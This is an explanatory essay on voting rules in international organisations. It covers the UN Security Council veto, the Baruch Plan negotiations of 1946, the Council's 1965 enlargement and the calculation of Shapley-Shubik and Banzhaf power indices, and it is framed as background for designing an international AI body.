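# How nuclear and security bodies divide power between states, and what their designs suggest for an international AI body

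## The ways an international body can give some states more power than others

Governments create international organisations by treaty to decide certain matters together, such as how much to lend a country in a financial crisis or whether to inspect a nuclear plant. Each organisation needs a rule for making decisions. The early ones required unanimity, because governments held that no decision could bind a sovereign state against its will. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries moved to majority votes, which governments accepted because the unions had narrow tasks and their delegates were technical experts rather than diplomats. After 1945 most United Nations agencies also used majority votes, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank gave richer members more votes. This history comes from Forethought's *An overview of some international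 organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review in a series on whether governments should build advanced AI jointly.

Giving every state one vote causes problems when states differ greatly in wealth, weapons or technology. A powerful state that expects smaller states to outvote it repeatedly may stay out, or join and then ignore decisions it dislikes. When bauxite producers founded an association, Australia, the only developed country among them, wanted decisions to be unanimous, and the others agreed so that Australia would join (Blake and Payton 2015, *Balancing design objectives*). The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. Forethought attributes this to the lack of weighted votes, though that explanation simplifies a long dispute.

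If a few states control the decisions, the rest have little reason to join, which is a problem for a body that needs their cooperation. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe the form that the dispute over control repeatedly takes, in which rich states demand more power because they pay more.

Every international body needs rules on four matters: who takes part in decisions, how many votes each participant has, how many votes a decision needs, and who can change these rules. Suppose, for example, that ten states set up a commission to inspect one another's chemical plants. States A and B own most of the plants and pay most of the budget. The other eight own few plants but lie downwind of them. A five-member council handles the commission's daily business.

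### Seats

A permanent seat belongs to a state named in the founding treaty. If the treaty names state A, A sits on the council for as long as the treaty is in force, even if all of A's plants close.

A designated seat depends on a judgement that the body makes repeatedly. For example, the outgoing council might give one seat each year to the state whose chemical industry it considers the most advanced. If state B got the seat this year, it would keep it until the council judged that state C had overtaken it.

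A state wins an elected seat for a fixed term through a vote of the wider membership. For example, the ten members elect D to the council for two years, after which another state takes the seat.

Permanent seats preserve the ranking of states from the year the body was founded. Designated seats can change hands as the ranking changes, but the sitting members judge how states rank, and they have a stake in the result. Elections favour states that many other members support, regardless of how advanced their technology is.

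### Votes and thresholds

A veto is the power of one state to stop a decision by voting against it, however the others vote. If state A has a veto and four other council members vote to inspect a plant in A, A can block the inspection by voting no. A veto can only block decisions, so A cannot use it to send inspectors to state B.

Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, based on contribution, use, size or negotiation. Suppose the full commission divides 100 votes roughly by budget contribution, so that A gets 40, B gets 20 and the other eight members get 5 each. A and B then hold 60 votes between them, so they can pass anything they agree on under a simple majority.

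A qualified majority is a required share of the votes larger than one half. If a decision needs 70 of the commission's 100 votes, A and B must win over at least two of the small states to pass it.

A blocking minority is a group just large enough to stop a decision that needs a qualified majority. If a decision needs 70 of the 100 votes, any group with at least 31 can block it. A can do this alone, so it has a veto even though the treaty doesn't explicitly grant one. B needs three small states to join it, and without A or B, seven of the eight small states must act together. Because vote shares are a poor guide to power, scholars calculate power indices from the whole voting rule, including the threshold.

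The United States is the only country that can block amendments to the IMF's founding treaty or changes to members' quotas, the shares on which votes depend, by itself. According to Forethought, these decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States holds 16.6% (World Inequality Database, 2026), so the other members, with 83.4%, cannot reach the threshold without it.

A body can also set a voting threshold for each group of states. The council of the International Seabed Authority has separate chambers for the largest consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, the largest investors in seabed mining, and the exporters of those minerals, with four states in each. Another twenty-four seats go mostly to developing countries. A decision of substance needs two thirds of the whole council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it, so three of the four investors can block a decision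 that the other thirty-three members support.

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member objects. Suppose the chair of a commission proposes inspecting every plant twice a year and asks whether anyone objects. One state thinks the plan wasteful but stays silent to avoid a quarrel, and the plan passes. If the rule had required ten spoken votes in favour, that state might have withheld its vote. The statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency defines consensus more loosely. If members cannot reach full consensus on a matter of substance, consensus counts as reached if no more than two of them object.

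Many bodies try for consensus and vote only if it fails. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) written rules provide for this, and the IMF's executive board rarely takes a formal vote. The voting rule still matters. Payton argues that states in such bodies bargain in "the shadow of the vote", meaning that everyone can work out who would win, and a state that would lose has little to gain by forcing a vote. At the Inter-American Development Bank, which also decides mostly by consensus, loan proposals have failed because they would not have won enough votes.

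### Who can change the rules

The amendment rule determines how long the other choices last. If changing the commission's treaty requires the votes of seven states including A, A can't lose its permanent seat unless it agrees to. Real thresholds vary a good deal. Forethought lists two thirds for the World Health Organization and 85% for the IMF.

Founders' choices tend to last. Blake and Payton note that members very rarely swap one voting system for another, and more often adjust the weights within the system they have. They list the IMF, the World Bank, the oil producers' organisation OPEC and the International Atomic Energy Agency among the organisations that kept their original rule. Weak states may do best at the rare moments when the rules are open to change. *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations* (Schneider 2011) examines how European Union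 members divide gains. It finds that weak states do badly in routine bargaining but gain leverage when a major reform is at stake.

Strong states can also get around an amendment rule by leaving and signing a new treaty. In the 1990s, some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade resisted new commitments that the largest traders wanted. The large traders withdrew and signed a new treaty creating the WTO, so the others had to follow them or lose their trade terms. Some governments complained of coercion, but nearly all had too much to lose by staying behind. No voting rule can prevent this tactic, but only a state whose absence hurts the others can use it.

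### Why no threshold suits everyone

Setting a voting threshold involves a tradeoff between what *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) calls decision costs and exploitation costs. Decision costs are the time, bargaining and abandoned proposals involved in finding enough votes. Exploitation costs fall on members that lose a vote and must accept the result. A higher threshold raises decision costs because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs because a majority can override fewer states.

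Suppose each of the ten states has one vote and an 80% chance of backing a typical proposal, independently of the others.

| Votes needed, out of 10 | Most members that can lose the vote | States needed to block | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 97% |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 68% |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

Moving from six votes to seven makes agreement only slightly harder and protects one more state. The last two steps to unanimity make it much harder. Unanimity is also harder to reach in larger bodies. If each member independently backs a proposal with a probability of 90%, a unanimous vote succeeds 59% of the time among five states, 21% among fifteen and about 1% among forty. These figures exaggerate the deadlock, because governments do not vote independently and they rewrite proposals to win over a holdout. But rewriting takes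 time and effort, and it often leaves a weaker proposal.

The effect of a voting rule depends heavily on how alike the members are. Ten states with similar industries will each win some votes and lose others, so none has much reason to fear a low threshold. But if a commission has two large chemical producers, A and B, and eight downwind neighbours, the same states will vote together each time. If each state has one vote and a simple majority decides, the neighbours can order costly inspections that A and B pay for. If votes are weighted by budget contributions, A and B can keep the inspections lax and leave the neighbours exposed to pollution. Each side therefore wants a threshold high enough to protect itself, but a threshold that protects both leaves the commission able to decide very little. *Insuring the weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans) makes the related point that a state's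 weakness inside an organisation depends both on its votes and on how far its wishes are from those of the other members, so a rich and well-armed state can be the one that regularly loses.

Posner and Sykes therefore predict low voting thresholds where members are similar. They also predict them where members are patient, presumably because a patient state can accept losing a vote now in order to win others later. They consider rich states more patient, so they conclude, in a passage that Forethought quotes, that bodies made up only of rich states will have lower thresholds than bodies that mix rich and poor states.

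Usually nobody can force an outvoted state to obey, though the discussion so far has assumed that it will. Maggi and Morelli (2003) modelled an organization with no outside enforcer, whose members comply only when doing so is in their own interest. In the model, unanimity is the best rule over a wide range of conditions, because a state that agreed to a decision has less reason to break it. Majority rule still works when members are similar and the stakes are modest, because a state will accept a small loss to preserve an arrangement from which it expects to gain. When the stakes are high, the temptation to defect is too strong. This changes the case for low voting thresholds in dangerous fields, because outvoted states may ignore a decision that passes easily.

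Founders can ease the conflict without changing the threshold. They can limit what a vote can do. Powerful states accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly partly because its resolutions do not bind them. Founders can also give members a right to leave. When governments designed the IMF in 1944, weak states feared what weighted votes might later bring, and Western powers offered them an exit clause. A State Department adviser said at the time that the power to withdraw "acts as a brake" on states with large votes. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, found exit clauses in 41% of founding treaties that require unanimity, 57% of those with equal votes and majority decisions, and 77% of those with weighted votes. These shares do not account for other differences between the treaties, but a regression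 in the paper's earlier draft, *Insuring the weak*, points the same way. An exit clause is riskier in a body that controls dangerous technology, because the state that leaves may be the one the others most want to watch.

Posner and Sykes consider every existing system unsatisfactory. They blame the intellectual difficulty of the problem more than great-power politics, and suggest quadratic voting, in which a member pays *n*² for *n* votes. A state that cares intensely about an issue can then outvote several that barely care, but each extra vote costs it more than the last. They doubt that governments will try it soon.

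### What founders chose in 266 organisations

Blake and Payton collected the original voting rules of 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Forethought rounds their count to about 45% deciding by majority, 35% by unanimity and 20% by weighted votes. The 35% includes both bodies where every member must vote in favour and consensus bodies, such as the military alliance NATO, where a decision passes if no member objects.

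Their statistical model links the choice of voting rule to what an organisation does and who founded it. Dealing with international security raises the predicted probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points, with the other features in the model held fixed. They suggest this is because states want control over anything that affects their survival. Being a bank or fund raises the predicted probability of weighted votes by 76 points, since these organisations cannot work without the members that provide the money. A great power among the founders also makes weighted votes more likely, but by only eight points. Unanimity becomes less likely as the number of founding members grows. For an organisation with none of these other features, its predicted probability is about 50% with five founding members, about 25% with fifteen, and close to zero above forty.

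These figures may not apply well to nuclear and security bodies. Blake and Payton could not find the rules of about a fifth of the organisations founded in the period. For the rest, they recorded one rule each, usually the one used by the body in which all members sit. They chose to leave out smaller councils with restricted membership, so their data cannot show how common permanent or designated seats are, or how well they work.

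States want a veto in a body that deals with security, but a body open to the whole world would be unworkable if every member had one. One solution is to let a small council make the decisions, and another is to limit membership to like-minded states. The UN Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions on peace and security that bind every member of the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not making weapons. Its Board of Governors can report to the Security Council a state that breaks its obligations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of states that export nuclear material and technology, and they agree among themselves what they will sell and on what conditions.

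## The Security Council veto and the Baruch Plan, 1944 to 1946

The Security Council replaced the council of the League of Nations, which had failed to stop Japan, Italy and Germany in the 1930s. Most League decisions needed the agreement of every council member present, so any member, large or small, could block action. The United Nations took its name from the alliance that fought those three states. According to the United Nations (2015), 26 governments signed the Declaration by United Nations in January 1942, promising to commit their full resources to the war and not to make a separate peace. The largest members of that alliance designed the Council assuming they would keep cooperating after the war.

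### What the three powers wanted

In the late summer of 1944, American, Soviet and British officials met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington to draft proposals for the United Nations. They agreed that the great powers should have permanent seats on its Security Council and that sanctions or force should need the consent of all of them. They could not agree on whether a great power should vote on a dispute to which it was a party.

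The Soviet Union wanted the veto to apply in every case. It expected little support from the other members, and the League had expelled it in 1939 for attacking Finland. Britain argued that no state should judge its own case. The United States wanted a veto over enforcement, partly because the Senate, which had kept the country out of the League, would have to approve the treaty. The American delegates came to accept the British view on disputes involving a great power.

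Voting was still the main open question in January 1945, as Secretary of State Edward Stettinius recorded in papers that the State Department's Office of the Historian later published. The Americans had drafted a compromise, and on 17 January Stettinius told President Roosevelt that the British would accept it. Roosevelt seemed ready to concede more. According to the State Department official Dean Acheson, at a meeting with senators on 11 January he had gone "further than expected towards agreement with the Russian view".

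Stettinius presented the compromise to Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin at Yalta on 6 February. Under the formula in the American memorandum, printed in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, each of the eleven members would have one vote. Procedural decisions would need any seven votes, and all other decisions would need seven votes including those of every permanent member. The compromise was that a party to a dispute would have to abstain while the Council was trying to settle it peacefully, but could still vote on sanctions or force.

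Churchill tested the formula on Hong Kong, then a British colony. If China demanded it back, Britain could not stop the Council from hearing the complaint or vote on a recommendation to negotiate, but it could veto any action to make it hand the colony over. Stalin accepted the formula the next day. TIME's *The Yalta Conference's Implications for the Future* correctly reported that he had conceded nothing on the veto over action against a great power. He had given up only the right to vote on the peaceful settlement of disputes involving the Soviet Union.

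### Why the smaller states signed

Fifty governments met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to turn the proposals into a treaty. Many disliked the Yalta formula because it let a permanent member block even a recommendation in a dispute between two other countries. It also meant the Council could never act against a permanent member, although the great powers were the states most able to start another world war. Herbert Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs, led a failed attempt to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes.

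The great powers defended the formula in a joint statement. During the drafting, according to American minutes also published by the Office of the Historian, the Chinese delegation asked for a passage denying that the veto was a new right, since permanent members of the League's council had always had one. That was true, but the League's other council members had one too. Under the Charter, only five states kept an individual veto. Decisions needed seven of eleven votes, so the six elected members could block one only if at least five of them acted together.

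The statement also required the votes of all the permanent members to decide whether a disputed question was procedural. A permanent member could therefore stop a matter from being treated as procedural, and then veto it.

Smaller states signed because they saw no prospect of a better treaty. Tom Connally, a senator and American delegate, told them they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, and tore up a copy of the draft as he spoke. An organisation without the United States or the Soviet Union would have repeated the League's weakness. The objectors got two concessions. The Charter has no exit clause, but the conference recorded an understanding that a member could withdraw in exceptional circumstances, for example if an amendment it had not accepted changed its rights. The Charter also provided that the General Assembly would consider, after ten years, whether to hold a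 conference to review it.

### The rules in the Charter

Article 23 names the Security Council's five permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the others for two-year terms. The Assembly should give weight first to a candidate's contribution to peace and security, and also to geographic balance. A state cannot serve two elected terms in a row. The Council had six elected members in 1945 and has had ten since 1965. The United Nations' *Chapter V* still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members, although the People's Republic of China and Russia now hold those seats. Article 23 does not require a state to meet any standard of power or wealth to keep a permanent seat.

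Article 27 sets the voting rule. The table gives the original thresholds of seven votes, which rose to nine when the Council grew, according to a United Nations note on amendments.

| Decision | Votes needed in 1945, out of 11 | Can a permanent member veto it? | What if that member is a party to the dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure, such as adding an item to the agenda | Any 7 | No | It may vote |
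| Recommending a peaceful settlement | 7, with all permanent members | Yes | It must abstain |
| Ordering sanctions or force | 7, with all permanent members | Yes | It may vote, and veto |

The veto comes from the Charter's requirement that decisions have "the concurring votes of the permanent members", although the Charter does not use the word "veto". In practice the Council does not count an abstention as a veto, so a permanent member must vote against a decision to block it.

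Article 108 requires two thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment, and then two thirds of all UN members, including every permanent member of the Security Council, to ratify it through their own constitutional procedures. With today's 193 members, 129 must ratify. An amendment fails if a permanent member such as France does not ratify it, even if the other 192 members do.

Article 109 allows for a conference to review the whole Charter. Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call one, so no permanent member can prevent it from meeting. But the conference's recommendations need the same ratifications as an ordinary amendment.

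This amendment rule protects itself as well as the veto. Suppose every other member wanted to take away France's seat. They would have to amend Article 23, which would need France's ratification. If they first tried to amend Article 108 to remove that requirement, that amendment would need France's ratification too. They could not expel France either, because Article 6 of the Charter lets the Assembly expel a member only on the Security Council's recommendation, which France could veto.

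Article 108 protects permanent members even more strongly than Article 27 does. A permanent member has to vote publicly against a resolution to stop it, but it can block an amendment just by not ratifying it, and the Charter sets no deadline for ratification. States created the World Trade Organization by leaving the old agreement and signing a new treaty. That would be hard to repeat here, because a rival security body would need the permanent members, whose privileges its founders would be trying to escape.

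### The Baruch Plan

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan six weeks after governments signed the Charter. In January 1946 the General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. Its members were Canada and the eleven states on the Security Council. The Commission decided by majority, so no state had a veto there. But it could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where five states had a veto.

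The American proposal began with a committee under Acheson, which produced the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* in March 1946. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the committee's main scientific adviser. He and his colleagues doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because processes that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. They wanted an international authority to own and run the dangerous parts of the industry.

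President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised two earlier presidents, to present the American plan. Baruch kept the idea of an authority and added punishment for violations. In his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of fissionable material, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. States could run research reactors and other less dangerous facilities under licence. Baruch argued that this would simplify inspection. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any such plant in national hands would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to work out what its owners intended.

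Baruch wanted states to agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the authority's plants. He pointed out that under the Charter, the Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed. He insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", though he limited this exception to atomic energy. He was concerned about speed, because a country that seized an international plant might need only twelve months to build a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, while one starting from nothing might need several years.

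Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its stock only after states had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. Control would take effect in stages, and the United States would release more technical information at each stage.

Baruch described the authority's powers at length but never said which states would govern it or how they would vote. He also left open how to remove the veto. The Soviet Union would have had to agree to give up its own veto, either by ratifying a Charter amendment or by signing a separate treaty that bound the permanent members not to use their vetoes against penalties under the treaty.

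### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). States would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones, which only the United States had. They would have three months to do so, according to an American government chronology in ICAAD's *Disarmament Negotiations*. Systems of control would come later, and each state would punish violators under its own laws.

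Gromyko also argued for keeping the veto "in any circumstances", as The Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946) reported. The Chinese and Mexican delegates supported removing it. The day after Gromyko spoke, Truman told reporters that he endorsed everything in Baruch's proposal, according to a Truman Library transcript (1946).

The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) lists three disagreements that Evatt, who chaired an informal subcommittee, identified in July. Delegates differed over whether to ban atomic weapons separately or as part of a wider system of control, what kinds of control the system needed, and how it would relate to the United Nations. The last of these included the veto. But in September scientists from all twelve countries agreed unanimously that they had no technical reason to think effective control impossible, though the Soviet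 member added that they had worked from limited information.

The Soviet position then shifted, as the historian David Holloway describes from Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose any verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve permanent inspection bodies within "the Security Council system", and Stalin agreed. In early December Molotov told the General Assembly's political committee that the veto would not apply to the inspectors' daily work. This narrowed the dispute over the veto to punishment, the one matter on which Baruch would not compromise.

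The Commission approved the principles of an American draft report on 20 December, and Gromyko stopped taking part in the discussion. The Polish delegate saw no benefit in any report until the permanent members agreed. Even without Gromyko, the working committee could not agree on a clause denying violators protection "by veto or otherwise", and it recorded the disagreement over those words and sent it to the full Commission.

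On 30 December the Commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. This majority achieved little because the next decision belonged to the Security Council. In March 1947 the Council asked the Commission to keep working. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution approving the Commission's reports, and the Council passed them to the General Assembly instead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In January 1952 the Assembly created a Disarmament Commission to deal with both atomic and conventional weapons, according to a later part of ICAAD's chronology.

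### Why the plan failed

The veto dispute hurt the Baruch Plan, but the plan would probably have failed anyway. TIME reported that within days of Baruch's speech, delegates were privately calling the no-veto clause "unrealistic". Secretary of State James Byrnes disagreed with Baruch about how much to stress the clause, according to TIME's *Atomic Diplomacy*. The clause also let Gromyko present his refusal as a defence of the Charter. According to the US Department of Energy's OSTI history, the Soviet Union was unwilling to surrender its veto, but it justified its abstention by objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

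Removing the veto would also have given the United States less protection than Baruch implied. Punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would probably have meant war, and whatever the Council voted, the other powers would still have had to decide whether to fight. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, doubted that Americans would attack a violator. He recalled that everyone had known about German and Japanese rearmament before the Second World War and had done little about it.

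Hancock recorded his doubts in *Memorandum of Conversation*, his notes of a discussion with Oppenheimer on 5 April 1946, ten weeks before Baruch's speech. The notes also record Oppenheimer's view that the proposed system was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system". Oppenheimer recommended making an honourable offer anyway, to find out whether the Soviet Union was willing to cooperate. He was talking about the March report, before Baruch added his demand on the veto, so he must have expected other parts of the plan to cause trouble.

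The order of disarmament was a more serious obstacle, because each side's plan put the risk on the other. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and plants to outsiders while the United States still had bombs. If the treaty had then collapsed, the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy and the United States would have kept its weapons. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

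This sequence predated Baruch. The March report, which Atomic Archive reproduces under its usual name, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, had already tied every stage of the transition to safeguards. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not agree to give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. The American monopoly also made compromise look unnecessary. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes Baruch's belief that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". The Soviet side held to its own order for years. In November 1948, its delegates still had instructions to treat production quotas as useless without a ban on the weapons.

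Some American officials thought inspection mattered most. Walter Bedell Smith, the ambassador in Moscow, wrote in June 1946 that Gromyko's proposal obscured "the basic issue, which is inspection". Stalin's approval of inspection bodies that autumn complicates this view, as does a Soviet proposal of June 1947 for periodic inspection of atomic plants. But the core of the American plan was to have foreigners own the mines and run the factories, which was much harder to accept than visits by inspectors. In January 1952 the Soviet Union offered to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, which removed much of the dispute over which should come first. It still wanted to stop the control body from interfering in states' domestic affairs.

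The Soviet bomb programme is the strongest single explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure. Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Holloway, writing for the Wilson Center, suggests that Soviet leaders followed the talks closely but may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so they had a reason to keep offering alternatives. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

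Gromyko was recalling these events long afterward, and he was not a neutral witness. He also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up American weapons, so it is hard to separate Soviet determination to build a bomb from the question of who would disarm first. Stalin had good reason to want a bomb as long as the United States kept its own. We cannot know whether he would have stopped if the Americans had disarmed first, because Truman never offered to do so.

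## How voting power is measured, and the Security Council's enlargement of 1965

The Baruch Plan would have removed the veto for one kind of offence. In 1965, governments amended the Charter's rules for the Security Council to add four elected seats, but they kept the veto. This is still the Council's only enlargement.

The United Nations began with 51 members and had about 110 by late 1963, many of them former colonies in Africa and Asia, but the Security Council still had only six elected seats. On 17 December 1963 the General Assembly adopted resolution 1991, which raised the Council from eleven members to fifteen and the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine (Felsenthal and Machover, *Voting power in the UN Security Council*, 2014). African and Asian states share five of the ten elected seats. Latin America and the Caribbean has two, Western Europe and its associated states two,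 and Eastern Europe one (Rablen, *United Nations Security Council Reform*, 2005).

The Assembly passed the resolution by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. The Republic of China was the only permanent member to vote for it. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so none of them could block the amendment there. All five permanent members then ratified it, and it took effect on 31 August 1965. They probably did so partly because a permanent member that refused to ratify would have been visibly responsible for denying the new states their seats, whereas a government that voted no in the Assembly was only one of eleven.

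The enlargement gave the new states more seats to compete for, but it is less clear whether each elected member had more power than before. Before 1965 the permanent members needed two of the six elected members' votes to pass a resolution, and afterwards they needed four of the ten. The number of elected members needed to block a resolution rose from five to seven.

### Three attempts to measure a vote

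A member's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power. In an example from *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017), three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes, and a simple majority decides. Any two of them can pass a proposal and none can pass one alone, so the member with 15% has as much power as the member with 48%. The same problem arises with real weighted votes, such as those of the European atomic energy body Euratom, and with vetoes.

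Power indices measure a member's chance of deciding the outcome of a vote, based only on the voting rule and not on what members want. This chance is called a priori voting power.

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose published the first proper treatment of voting power in 1946. In their history of the field, *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) trace his interest to the new United Nations and the hope that it would grow into a world government. Penrose assumed that everyone else votes at random. A member whose vote never matters would still be on the winning side half the time, so he measured power by how far a member's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half.

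He also proposed that a nation's power in a world assembly should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters, because a citizen's chance of deciding a national vote is inversely proportional to that square root. A country with a hundred times as many voters as its neighbour therefore needs only ten times the power for its citizens to have equal influence. Other researchers largely ignored this work for decades, perhaps because the Cold War ended the hopes behind it.

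In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) adapted a formula from game theory that Shapley had published a year earlier for games in which players form coalitions. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented Penrose's approach in 1965. The US Supreme Court had ruled that citizens' votes should be worth the same as far as possible, and Banzhaf criticised the idea that legislatures could achieve this by weighting their members' votes.

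### The two indices and the power to act

A hypothetical council has three members, A, B and C, and needs at least two votes to act, including A's. Three groups can win: A with B, A with C, and all three together.

Suppose members join in support of a proposal one at a time. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which its vote completes a winning group. For example, if a proposal needs the votes of A and at least one of B and C, the three members can join in six orders. B completes the winning group in the order A, B, C, and C completes it in the order A, C, B. A completes it in the other four, so A has 67% of the power and B and C have 17% each.

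For a council of *n* members, there are *n*! orders, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Take a group of *s* members that loses without member *i* and wins with it. The *s* members ahead of *i* can stand in any order, and so can the *n* − *s* − 1 members behind it. This gives the formula

Shapley-Shubik index of *i* = sum of [*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!],

where the sum covers every group that loses without *i* and wins with it.

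The Banzhaf index ignores the order. List all the winning groups and count, for each member, the groups that would lose if it left. If *c* is a member's count, then

Banzhaf index of *i* = *c* for member *i* / total of *c* for all members.

A is essential to all three winning groups, B to one and C to one. Their indices are 60%, 20% and 20%.

Dividing the same count by 2^(*n* − 1), the number of ways the other members can vote, gives the chance that a member decides the outcome if everyone votes by tossing a coin. Here that chance is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for each of the others. Penrose's first measure was half this figure.

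In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman added a measure for the whole body. The power to act is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes under which a proposal passes:

Power to act = number of winning groups / 2^*n*.

The three-member council has three winning groups out of eight combinations, so its power to act is 37.5%.

### The Council before and after 1965

The usual calculation follows the wording of Article 27 and requires a yes vote from every permanent member. In today's Council, an elected member then completes a winning group only if it comes ninth in line, behind all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected ones. There are C(9,3) = 84 ways to choose those three. The eight members ahead can stand in 8! orders and the six behind in 6!, so the elected member's Shapley-Shubik index is

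C(9,3) × 8! × 6! / 15! = 0.19%.

The ten elected members together have 1.9% of the voting power, and the five permanent members have 98.1%, or 19.6% each. Heller (2026), in *The Shapley-Shubik power index for weighted voting games*, got matching figures by simulating 200,000 random voting orders.

In the Council of 1945, an elected member had to come seventh to cast the deciding vote, behind the permanent five and one of the other five elected members. This happens in 5 × 6! × 4! / 11! = 0.22% of orders. The six elected members together held 1.3% of the voting power, and the permanent five held 98.7%. Enlargement raised the elected group's share by more than 40%, but each elected seat's share fell by about 14%.

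The Banzhaf index is calculated from the possible winning groups, each of which needs the permanent five and at least four of the ten elected members. Adding up the ways to choose four to ten elected members gives 210 + 252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 848 winning groups. Each permanent member is essential to all 848. An elected member is essential only to the 84 winning groups that include it and have exactly nine members. Adding these counts for all fifteen members gives 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080, so each permanent member's share is 848/5,080 = 16.7% and each elected member's is 84/5,080 = 1.65%.

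| | 11 members, 7 votes needed | 15 members, 9 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik: each permanent member | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| Shapley-Shubik: each elected member | 0.22% | 0.19% |
| Shapley-Shubik: all elected members | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Banzhaf: each permanent member | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Banzhaf: each elected member | 1.59% | 1.65% |
| Banzhaf: all elected members | 9.5% | 16.5% |
| Power to act | 2.8% | 2.6% |

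So the two indices disagree about whether a single elected seat gained or lost power. A larger Banzhaf share doesn't settle the question, because a member's share and its chance of deciding the outcome can move in opposite directions when a rule changes. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of three members who decide unanimously and then admit a fourth, while still requiring three votes. Proposals now pass more easily, and each original member's chance of deciding the outcome rises from 1/4 to 3/8. Yet its Banzhaf share falls from 1/3 to 1/4, because the new member has power too. On the Council, Banzhaf shares and chances of deciding a vote moved in the same direction. If every member votes by coin toss, an elected member's chance of deciding the outcome rose from 0.49% to 0.51%, while a permanent member's fell from 5.6% to 5.2%.

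These changes are small, and each permanent member kept its veto. France and the Soviet Union therefore lost little voting power by ratifying the amendment, although the figures do not explain why either government changed its mind.

The Council's power to act was low before enlargement and stayed low. Of the 32,768 ways that fifteen states can vote yes or no, 848 pass a resolution, or 2.6%. This is mostly because of the vetoes; if any nine votes were enough, 9,949 combinations would pass, or 30%. The figure is useful for comparing voting rules but is a poor forecast of what the Council will do, because governments negotiate before they vote and the Council passes far more than 2.6% of the drafts put to it. The figure is also easy to get wrong, and Felsenthal and Machover had to correct both Coleman's figure for the Council and one of their own.

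Neither index includes a state's chance of sitting on the Council, which may have mattered more to the new members. The United Nations had about 110 members, and the enlargement raised the average chance that a state outside the permanent five held a seat in a given year from about 6% to 9%. By 2005 the chance was 5.4%, by Rablen's estimate, because membership had grown to 191.

### Why the indices disagree about the elected ten

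The ten elected members together hold 1.9% of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index and 16.5% on the Banzhaf index. A permanent member is about 105 times as powerful as an elected one on the first index and ten times as powerful on the second.

The gap comes from different assumptions about how likely members are to support a proposal, which Napel sets out. The Banzhaf calculation gives each member an independent 50% chance of supporting any proposal. The Shapley-Shubik index results if that chance is the same for every member but varies between proposals, and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

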